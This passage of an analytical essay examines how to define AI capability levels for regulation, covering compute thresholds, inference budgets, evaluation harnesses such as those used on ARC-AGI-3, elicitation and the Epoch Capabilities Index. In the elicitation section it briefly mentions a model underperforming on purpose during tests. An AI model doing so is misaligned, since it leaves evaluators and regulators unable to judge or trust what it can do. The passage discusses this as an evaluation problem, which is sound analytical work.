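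Caparelli Piochi puts DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold, and notes that the model matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model could get close to the frontier of its time without crossing that threshold. It is weaker evidence that extra thinking made up for lower training compute, because o1 is also a reasoning model and OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute.

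The evidence from the largest dataset is more mixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models to estimate how well a model with a given amount of pre-training could do after post-training. They estimated the score that 98% of models with that much pre-training would not exceed, which is less sensitive to outliers than the single best score. For 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, the estimates were 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on difficult science questions.

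Limits fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks, to within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Pre-training compute also predicted what a model could achieve after post-training more reliably than it predicted the model's scores before post-training. Both results support using compute in law, since a regulator cares about what a developer could get a model to do.

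Mathematics was the main exception, because its limit kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the hard problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

The mathematics figures are weaker evidence against thresholds than they appear, because they hold model size fixed but not compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so training a recent 13-billion-parameter model may have taken many times the compute of an early one. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by compute, the limit in mathematics rose mainly among those with the most pre-training. They left post-training compute out of their totals, so some of the improvement may come from longer reinforcement learning, which the EU's count would include.

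### Extra inference after training

Inference compute used after release doesn't count as training at all. Ord made this the basis of an argument against compute thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which he published in February, eight months before the report mentioned above. He suggested a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If a user runs a 10²⁴ model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four tenfold increases, the rule gives:

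24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its developer never came near the threshold.

Few people could afford heavy inference for every question, but someone might pay for it on a handful of important tasks. A legislator could try to add inference to the threshold, but Ord worried that the law would then regulate dangerous uses of a model as well as dangerous models, and that the same model would be above the line for one user and below it for another. He also considered a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference, but thought it would complicate the rules and blur the boundary.

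In February he wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm" of governance by compute thresholds. In October he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" them, and the heading changed from "breaking" the strategy to complicating it. He kept the example of the 10²⁴ model but added that thresholds need not be abandoned. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models are still likely to be above the threshold. The October version is easier to defend, because the example shows that some models below a threshold can be dangerous but is not an argument against regulating those above it.

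Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on public benchmark results. He found that in every period he examined, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given amount of inference. He did the work as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI doesn't necessarily share his conclusions.

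Ruiloba Portilla estimated that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. This is close to Ord's rate, because 1 divided by 0.7 is 1.43. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a 10²⁴ model would need about 16,000 times the inference compute to match a 10²⁷ one, compared with Ord's 10,000. The main disagreement is about whether the smaller model would stop improving before then.

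His data can't settle this very precisely. On one science benchmark, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10²⁵ reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. The smaller model probably also uses less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute would be smaller still. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate, and his analysis doesn't cover running a model many times and keeping the best answer.

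The number of tokens at which performance stops improving has also risen on most of the benchmarks. So his results are a fair answer to the claim that inference has already made thresholds useless, but they give less assurance about later models.

### Extra inference during training

Ord's second case resembles Karpathy's "staircase of improvement". A model thinks for a long time about each problem, and the developer trains a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning. The new model then thinks for a long time about harder problems, and the process repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It ended up far stronger than any human when it searched through possible moves, and played at about a professional level without searching. Ord was unsure whether the method would work as well for language models, and noted in October that no company was yet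 known to have used it successfully on them.

Ord assumed that this compute would count towards the EU threshold. That is right if the developer keeps training the same model. Ten rounds that each take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write the data and train on it would total 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Ord also allowed for a fresh model in each round, with each earlier model serving only as a teacher. If the Commission regards the last student as a new model, its total is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves out the nine earlier rounds. If the Commission regards all ten as one model, and the first was already over the threshold, it could apply the law without adding up the rounds.

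Ord himself was concerned about timing, because a company could improve a model for months while keeping it for internal use, and the EU's duties apply only to models put on the European market. The European Commission interprets this fairly broadly, to include internal use that is essential for providing a product to others. It is debatable whether using a model to write training data for the next product counts as essential.

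Ruiloba Portilla found this second case harder to dismiss. Developers are building models that are small relative to the amount of text they are trained on, which makes it cheaper to produce synthetic data in large quantities. He also estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a factor of about 73 a year. These trends make the process affordable, but they don't show that any company is using it.

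### Compute as a first filter

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to select the models that deserve a closer look. The EU law works roughly this way, because it allows for mistakes in both directions. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue, using benchmark results, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof and can't rely on the safeguards it has added. Below the threshold, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A model like DeepSeek-R1 could therefore come under the stricter rules without a change to the threshold.

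This makes exact counting less important, but someone must then use something other than compute to decide which models are equivalent to the most advanced ones. The Commission also has to notice capable models below the threshold, which their developers had no duty to report.

Ord suggested that regulators might rely more on tests of what models can do with plenty of inference compute. He noted that the EU's law would permit this change but California's SB 53 would not.

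## Fixing how much inference compute and which tools the model gets

A regulator who follows Ord's suggestion to test models with plenty of inference compute has to decide how much to use. A model's score depends on how much inference compute it uses during the test. If the definition of a capability level doesn't specify the amount of compute, two competent assessors can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model has reached that level.

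### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to let the model try again. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, its attempts are independent of each other, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. The chance that n attempts include at least one success is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The model solves the problem 40% of the time when given 10 attempts and 99% of the time when given 100. A tester who allows only one attempt would probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem, even though a tester who allows 100 would count it as solved by the same model.

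In practice, a model that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason. The 5% might be an average over many problems, with the model succeeding 10% of the time on half of them and never on the rest. Ten attempts would then solve 33% of the problems, and no number of attempts could solve more than 50%.

This effect can be large in practice. OpenAI's model launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved 96% within four.

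A checker that makes mistakes imposes a different limit. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Each attempt by the original model then has a 5% chance of producing an accepted correct answer and a 4.75% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. The first accepted answer is correct only 51% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. A programmer can run tests and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but a patient who receives ten different diagnoses has no comparable way to check which is right.

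A model can also use its compute budget on one long attempt. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling and calls separate attempts parallel scaling. It argues that the best mix of the two depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and the compute available.

### What larger budgets add

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured both kinds of scaling in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same harness, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run.

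Runs this long don't fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the harness used compaction, in which the model wrote a summary to replace the older text. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved.

For each benchmark, the table compares results at the largest commonly used budget with results at the larger budget in the study. The last column, which McFadyen and colleagues did not publish, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

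| Benchmark | Increase in budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
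| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows why the budget range matters. Its score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by only 37%. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would raise the score by about as much as on FrontierMath, although such a small change can't support extrapolating that far. The FrontierMath gain is also uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each one is worth more than eight points. That gain also varied widely between models.

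Further attempts raised the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points when it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Someone who could give that feedback would usually know the answer already, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how useful the model would be to an ordinary user.

Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, including answers that the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

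Dividing the same total budget among ten separate runs also changed the results. On HealthBench, where longer runs barely helped, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose only from 67% to 70%. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so reaching them in practice would again require a perfect checker. The newest models sometimes did worse when the budget was divided. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better on FrontierMath with one long run. A level that specifies only "10 million tokens" therefore leaves out an important setting, which is how those tokens are divided among runs.

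### Larger budgets in cyber tests

McFadyen and colleagues also drew on AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different set of models. One test consists of 71 tasks in which the model must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried, although a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens counted as improving.

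The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the end of the budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving, probably because it couldn't do the later steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the attack.

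In both tests, the model received confirmation when it succeeded, which is realistic because an attacker would find out anyway. The budgets are realistic too. AISI's earlier reports give cost caps of $60 for the first test and about $80 for the second, apparently per attempt, which most criminals could afford. A safety test capped at a few million tokens would have understated what these models could do for someone with ordinary means.

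Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. Across the benchmarks, they solved harder tasks and were more reliable, but they didn't consistently use fewer tokens. Comparing models at one small budget can therefore understate progress between generations.

Many published scores can't be compared at equal budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including system cards, company announcements and leaderboards. They found that 69% gave no token budget and 46% didn't state how many answers the model could submit. Developers could fix these simple omissions by publishing the numbers.

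### Combining training and inference compute

A single measure could in principle cover both kinds of compute by adding their logarithms, with a weight w for inference:

log₁₀(training compute) + w × log₁₀(inference compute ÷ usual inference compute)

Ord's rule of thumb implies a w of 0.7, and Ruiloba Portilla's estimate gives nearly the same weight. There is also some support for using logarithms. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say that accuracy has been observed to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and their theoretical model reproduces this pattern.

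No single weight works for every task and model. Ord's weight might be roughly right for some mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a single run gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens, so the right weight there is close to zero.

The total also keeps rising after performance stops improving. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off within the tested budgets, while most later models continued to improve. An assessor could estimate w for one family of models on one kind of task and use it within the range of budgets tested. Outside that range, two systems with the same total may perform very differently.

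The formula also leaves out the harness, which can change a score even when the model uses less compute.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

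The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction when the history gets long. If a capability level required 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would fail with the Standard harness and pass with the Provider Adapter harness.

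ARC Prize ran each harness at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The table rounds each cost to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
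| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Standard harness, the best score also cost the least, and with the Provider Adapter, the cost fell steadily as effort rose. A model that thinks harder about each move may need fewer moves. High effort therefore does not always mean high inference compute, and a definition should state the compute the model actually used.

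The harness mattered more than the effort setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Small differences within either column mean less, since ARC Prize runs each test once rather than averaging several runs. Its testing policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet all 12 results cost more than that. Either ARC Prize made an exception for Astra or it counts costs differently in the policy and the results.

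OpenAI had objected to the official harness five weeks earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings and reran the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

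OpenAI concluded that benchmarks measure a model together with its settings, and that testers should use the settings its customers use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, so removing that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, partly agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

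After Astra's results, ARC Prize decided to publish both scores with clear labels, because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer made for it. Publishing both seems the right solution. The dispute was mostly about an unstated setting, since 62.7% and 99.9% don't contradict each other when each is reported with its harness.

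Whoever defines the level still has to choose a harness, and the choice depends on the purpose. The Provider Adapter is more relevant to what a paying customer could do with Astra. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, although it doesn't measure the "bare" model either, since losing its reasoning might reduce performance less for a model that handles memory differently.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated these figures without the caveat. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

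Tools make it harder to compare models with people. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote programs to plan its route, handle combat and predict how the guards moved. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

Agreement about the harness didn't settle whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra qualifies, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended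 goals, unlike the real world.

### Why failure does not show inability

In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score suggested that the model mostly couldn't learn unfamiliar games. Three weeks later, with the same parameters but two different settings, it did nearly three times as well on the public games. A model that fails a task in one set-up may succeed in another, so a failure is weaker evidence about what the model can do than a success is.

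This asymmetry is why assessors put effort into elicitation. They try different prompts, tools, budgets and harnesses, and sometimes fine-tune the model on similar tasks. Somebody may always find a better method later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that developers can't predict everything that outsiders will build around a model after its release. When elicitation fails, assessors can therefore honestly report only which methods they tried, at what cost, and that none of them worked.

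Even McFadyen and colleagues, who used very large inference budgets, describe their results as a lower bound. They used one simple harness and didn't tune it for each benchmark.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin offer a more general account, in which a model's capability is what it would do if it tried. On this account, a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be capable of writing one, so an assessor has to get past the refusal to find out.

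The account doesn't settle how much help the model should get while it tries. Sol was presumably trying to win the games under both harnesses, yet its scores differed by a factor of three. Saying that the official harness prevented it from trying properly would require a definition of "properly" that covers memory, tools and time. Human ability has a milder form of the same problem, since few people can multiply six-digit numbers in their heads but most can do it with paper. A model may also underperform on purpose, and then a failed test doesn't show what it can do or what it would do if it tried.

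A more practical standard is what somebody could get the model to do, rather than what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues observe that developers increasingly consider an actor with given resources and time. For example, an assessor might ask what five competent programmers could achieve with the model in three months and $100,000 of inference compute. That question has a much more definite answer, although people could disagree about who counts as "competent", and five other programmers could get a different result.

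### Gains from outside the model

Goemans and colleagues sort improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training into three main kinds.

Inference gain is the improvement in a model's performance from using more compute when it runs. Small models can sometimes match larger ones this way. For example, a method that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts enabled a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to match o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, though the result may be partly due to the Qwen model's newer training.

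Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, teams of cooperating AIs and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first AI agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. Once someone finds a good design, others can easily copy it.

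Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers don't have. A government might connect a model to classified weapons research, secret software flaws or data on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues concede that outsiders can't estimate the size of these gains. They also discuss gains that might matter more later, including those from giving models robot bodies or letting them keep learning after release.

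Inference gain is the easiest kind for an assessor to handle, because they can measure performance at several budgets and extrapolate cautiously. Systems gain is harder to forecast because a new design can bring a sudden improvement. An outside assessor can't test asset gain at all. A definition can exclude restricted assets, but a level defined that way wouldn't measure what a government could do with the model.

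The categories also overlap. AISI's longest runs needed compaction, a systems feature, to use millions of tokens, so their results don't isolate the effect of inference compute. The boundary between system and model also shifts. Retaining a model's reasoning would once have counted as a special addition, but OpenAI now trains its models with it. If a developer makes last year's harness part of standard training, the same improvement counts as a gain in the model instead of a systems gain.

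Most of the researchers who proposed this taxonomy work at Google DeepMind, which develops models and might welcome rules that also apply to companies building on them. That is a reason to examine their governance proposals carefully, but it doesn't affect the distinction between the three kinds of gain.

### How much the budget matters beside new models

The t-AGI scale, which rates an AI by the length of task it can handle, needs a budget for inference. Without one, it is unclear whether an AI counts as an eight-hour AI if it can complete a task that takes a person eight hours, but only by using an absurd amount of compute. The obvious choice of budget is the cost of the human, much as Greenblatt allows a company to spend as much on inference as on salaries.

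The cost of a human can be measured in several ways. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, not counting bonuses. It also calculated that the electricity to power a human brain for the length of an attempt would cost 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. An employer would use the payment to testers, but someone comparing the efficiency of brains and computers might use the electricity cost.

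One reply to the objection is that the budget won't matter much in practice. If absurd spending gets only slightly more out of a model than reasonable spending does, most new models will improve on their predecessors by more than that difference. New models will then soon do at a reasonable cost what today's models can do only at an absurd one, so the definition can remain a little vague.

Some of the evidence supports this. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the tasks within four attempts, but Astra solved 88.0% in one. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of about 73 a year also supports it. If that rate continued, in about 13 months the normal budget would be enough for a result that now takes 100 times as much. Even spending 10,000 times the normal budget would bring a result forward by only a little over two years.

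Goemans and colleagues consider a related objection, that the underlying model still limits what a harness or extra compute can achieve. They point out that impressive systems such as Big Sleep mostly used models at or near the frontier. They reply that non-model gains let more people reach dangerous abilities, even if the most advanced models still set the upper limit. Both claims can be true, since the objection is about the best that anyone can achieve and the reply is about what an ordinary attacker can do.

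On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 37 points higher with one harness than with another. The higher score also cost less, so the improvement didn't come from extra spending. The results don't refute the reply, but they show that a definition with a fixed budget can still leave out the harness, which matters as much as the budget.

AISI's results are a more serious challenge because newer models tended to gain more from large budgets than older ones did. The gap between what models can do with reasonable spending and with absurd spending may therefore grow on difficult tasks, even as each particular task gets cheaper. The cyber tests also suggest that budgets well above the usual ones can still be affordable for many people.

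The reply works best for broad levels and rough dates. A forecaster who expects AI to outdo human experts sometime in the 2030s can ignore a difference of a year or two. That difference matters to an assessor who must decide whether a particular model has reached a level this month, especially if an attacker could do serious harm by succeeding in just one of a hundred attempts.

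## Combining many tests into one scale and dividing it into levels

A level can specify the budget and the harness but still rest on a single benchmark. A benchmark doesn't stay useful for long, because it can't distinguish the leading models once they all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so more than four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

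### How the index works

The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula is a logistic function, which makes an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%. For a model at 150, α(C − D) is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the expected score is 73%. A model at 160 should score 88%. The first ten points of capability above the benchmark's difficulty add 23 percentage points to the expected score, but the next ten add only 15, because the curve flattens near the top.

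The slopes of real benchmarks differ a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two have the same difficulty, but to raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points for WeirdML and about 13 for ARC-AGI.

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, by using other models that share some benchmarks with each.

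The scores can't determine where zero is or how large a point is. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling every C and D and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and an ECI of zero has no special meaning. Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

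The index doesn't fix the resources a model gets. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, explains that the index it relied on takes each model's best score on each benchmark across all the settings tested. Epoch AI therefore lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.55 both with thinking switched off and with 120,000 tokens of thinking. An ECI level reflects a model's best tested set-up, which may cost far more to run than its usual one.

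### A line at 162

Suppose a rule took effect at an ECI of 162. The table shows how the published scores of two models changed after their release.

| Date of the estimate | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | 159 | Not yet released |
| June 2026 | 160 | 161 |
| About July 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 |
| A later table that includes models from August | 161.71 | 162.48 |

The April figure is secondhand, from Tech Jack Solutions (2026), and the June figures come from a news report by ProPakistani. The last two rows come from Epoch AI itself. Between those two rows, Fable 5 moves from below the line to above it, although it is the same model, and GPT-5.5 Pro gets closer to the line but does not cross it. Across the table, the two models also switch order twice.

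Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that scores can shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed, because the program fits all the models together. New test results for a model can also move its score, and Epoch AI doesn't separate the two causes for Fable 5. The method seems to have changed as well, since the July table gives GPT-5 an uncertainty interval and the later one treats it as a fixed point. Revisions can also lower a score, as when OpenAI's o3-pro went from 148.75 in an earlier Epoch AI table to 147.51 in the later one.

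These changes are small compared with the pace of AI progress. The highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5's revision of 1.48 points equals less than six weeks of progress. A forecaster could ignore a revision that small, but a company that had to decide whether the rule applied to Fable 5 would need to take it into account.

Lawmakers could prevent this by freezing the index, as *Frontier Lag* did by using a fixed copy of Epoch AI's data from April 2026. An assessor would keep the difficulties and slopes from that copy and estimate only the new model's capability. The same test results would then always give the same number.

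A frozen index would eventually stop distinguishing the strongest models, though. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends are weak evidence of how capable the model is. A model that got nearly everything right on the frozen tests would clearly be above the old threshold, but nobody could tell whether it had reached a higher one without adding harder benchmarks. Adding them requires estimating their difficulty, which may again change the index scores of existing models.

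### Whether one number is enough

The formula implies that a more capable model has a higher expected score on every benchmark, but real models don't follow this pattern. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified.

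The single number still predicts benchmark scores quite well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation is noise, such as differences in harness, but the Claude and Gemini results suggest that some of it reflects real differences in skill.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for the smallest set of factors that could explain standard benchmark results. A single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors explained about 97%. The second mostly reflected reasoning and the third programming. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that capabilities were less unified. Across 29 models and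 27 tasks, three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the results better than one. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data they used, which found a general component and a second one that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the general factor explains more of the variation in scores when a study includes models with a wider range of capability. Suppose models' general capabilities are spread evenly between 100 and 160, and each model's score in a particular field differs from its general level with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance from general capability is 60² ÷ 12 = 300 and the variance from specialisation is 3² = 9, so general capability explains 97% of the total. If the study includes only models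 between 158 and 162, the variance from general capability falls to 4² ÷ 12 = 1.3, which is 13% of the total.

A single index therefore separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 well but is much worse at ranking this year's leading models. Thresholds usually concern those models, so the index works least well for the models regulators would most want to use it on.

Epoch AI partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. It gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. If the line were at 158, this model would be above the line in mathematics and below it overall. Both results are valid, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the rule. For a rule about hacking, the cybersecurity index is the obvious choice, especially as it includes tests that the general index omits. Epoch AI acknowledges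 that a highly specialised model can get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field.

An overall score also depends on how the tests are divided. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any evidence. Splitting a coding test this way would probably raise the scores of Claude models relative to Gemini models. As with the "arbitrary" mathematical statements, a convention can settle what to include, but the data can't show which convention is correct.

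### Ladders written in words

A number like 162 doesn't tell a reader what a model can do. Several organisations have instead written ladders whose levels have descriptions.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) defined five levels of performance in *Levels of AGI*. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Virtuoso systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. They rated narrow systems separately from general ones, and placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at Emerging on the general scale.

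Bloomberg's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* made OpenAI's five-level scale public in July 2024. The levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents that can take actions, innovators that can aid in invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI told its staff at the time that it was at the first level and close to the second.

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, which sets out five-level scales for nine areas, including language, creativity, vision and robotics. Level 5 is broadly equivalent to human ability. The OECD put AI at level 2 or 3 in each area as of late 2024.

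*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Ladder | Who assigns the level | Evidence | How a mixed profile counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Nobody officially; its authors gave examples | Comparison with skilled adults, but no fixed set of tests | A general system must reach the level on "most" cognitive tasks |
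| OpenAI's five levels | OpenAI | No published test | Not stated |
| OECD indicators | The OECD with outside experts | Benchmarks where they exist, otherwise expert judgement | Nine separate ratings with no overall level |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Anyone who runs the tests; its authors rated GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Tests based on a theory of human cognitive abilities | The ten scores are added up |

Adding the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A future model could score 90% overall and still get zero for memory storage, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a total can hide a crippling gap. The OECD avoids this problem by keeping its ratings separate, which is more informative but gives lawmakers nine ratings instead of one. Its ratings also describe the state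 of the art across all AI, so they don't show whether a particular model has reached a level.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how much a model's level can depend on the ladder used. There is a good case for placing it at level 4, "innovators", on OpenAI's ladder. OpenAI describes it as the state of the art in using computers, which covers the agent level, and credits it with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If mathematics counts as invention, that is enough for level 4. The launch announcement doesn't show that Astra could do the work of a whole organisation, which is level 5.

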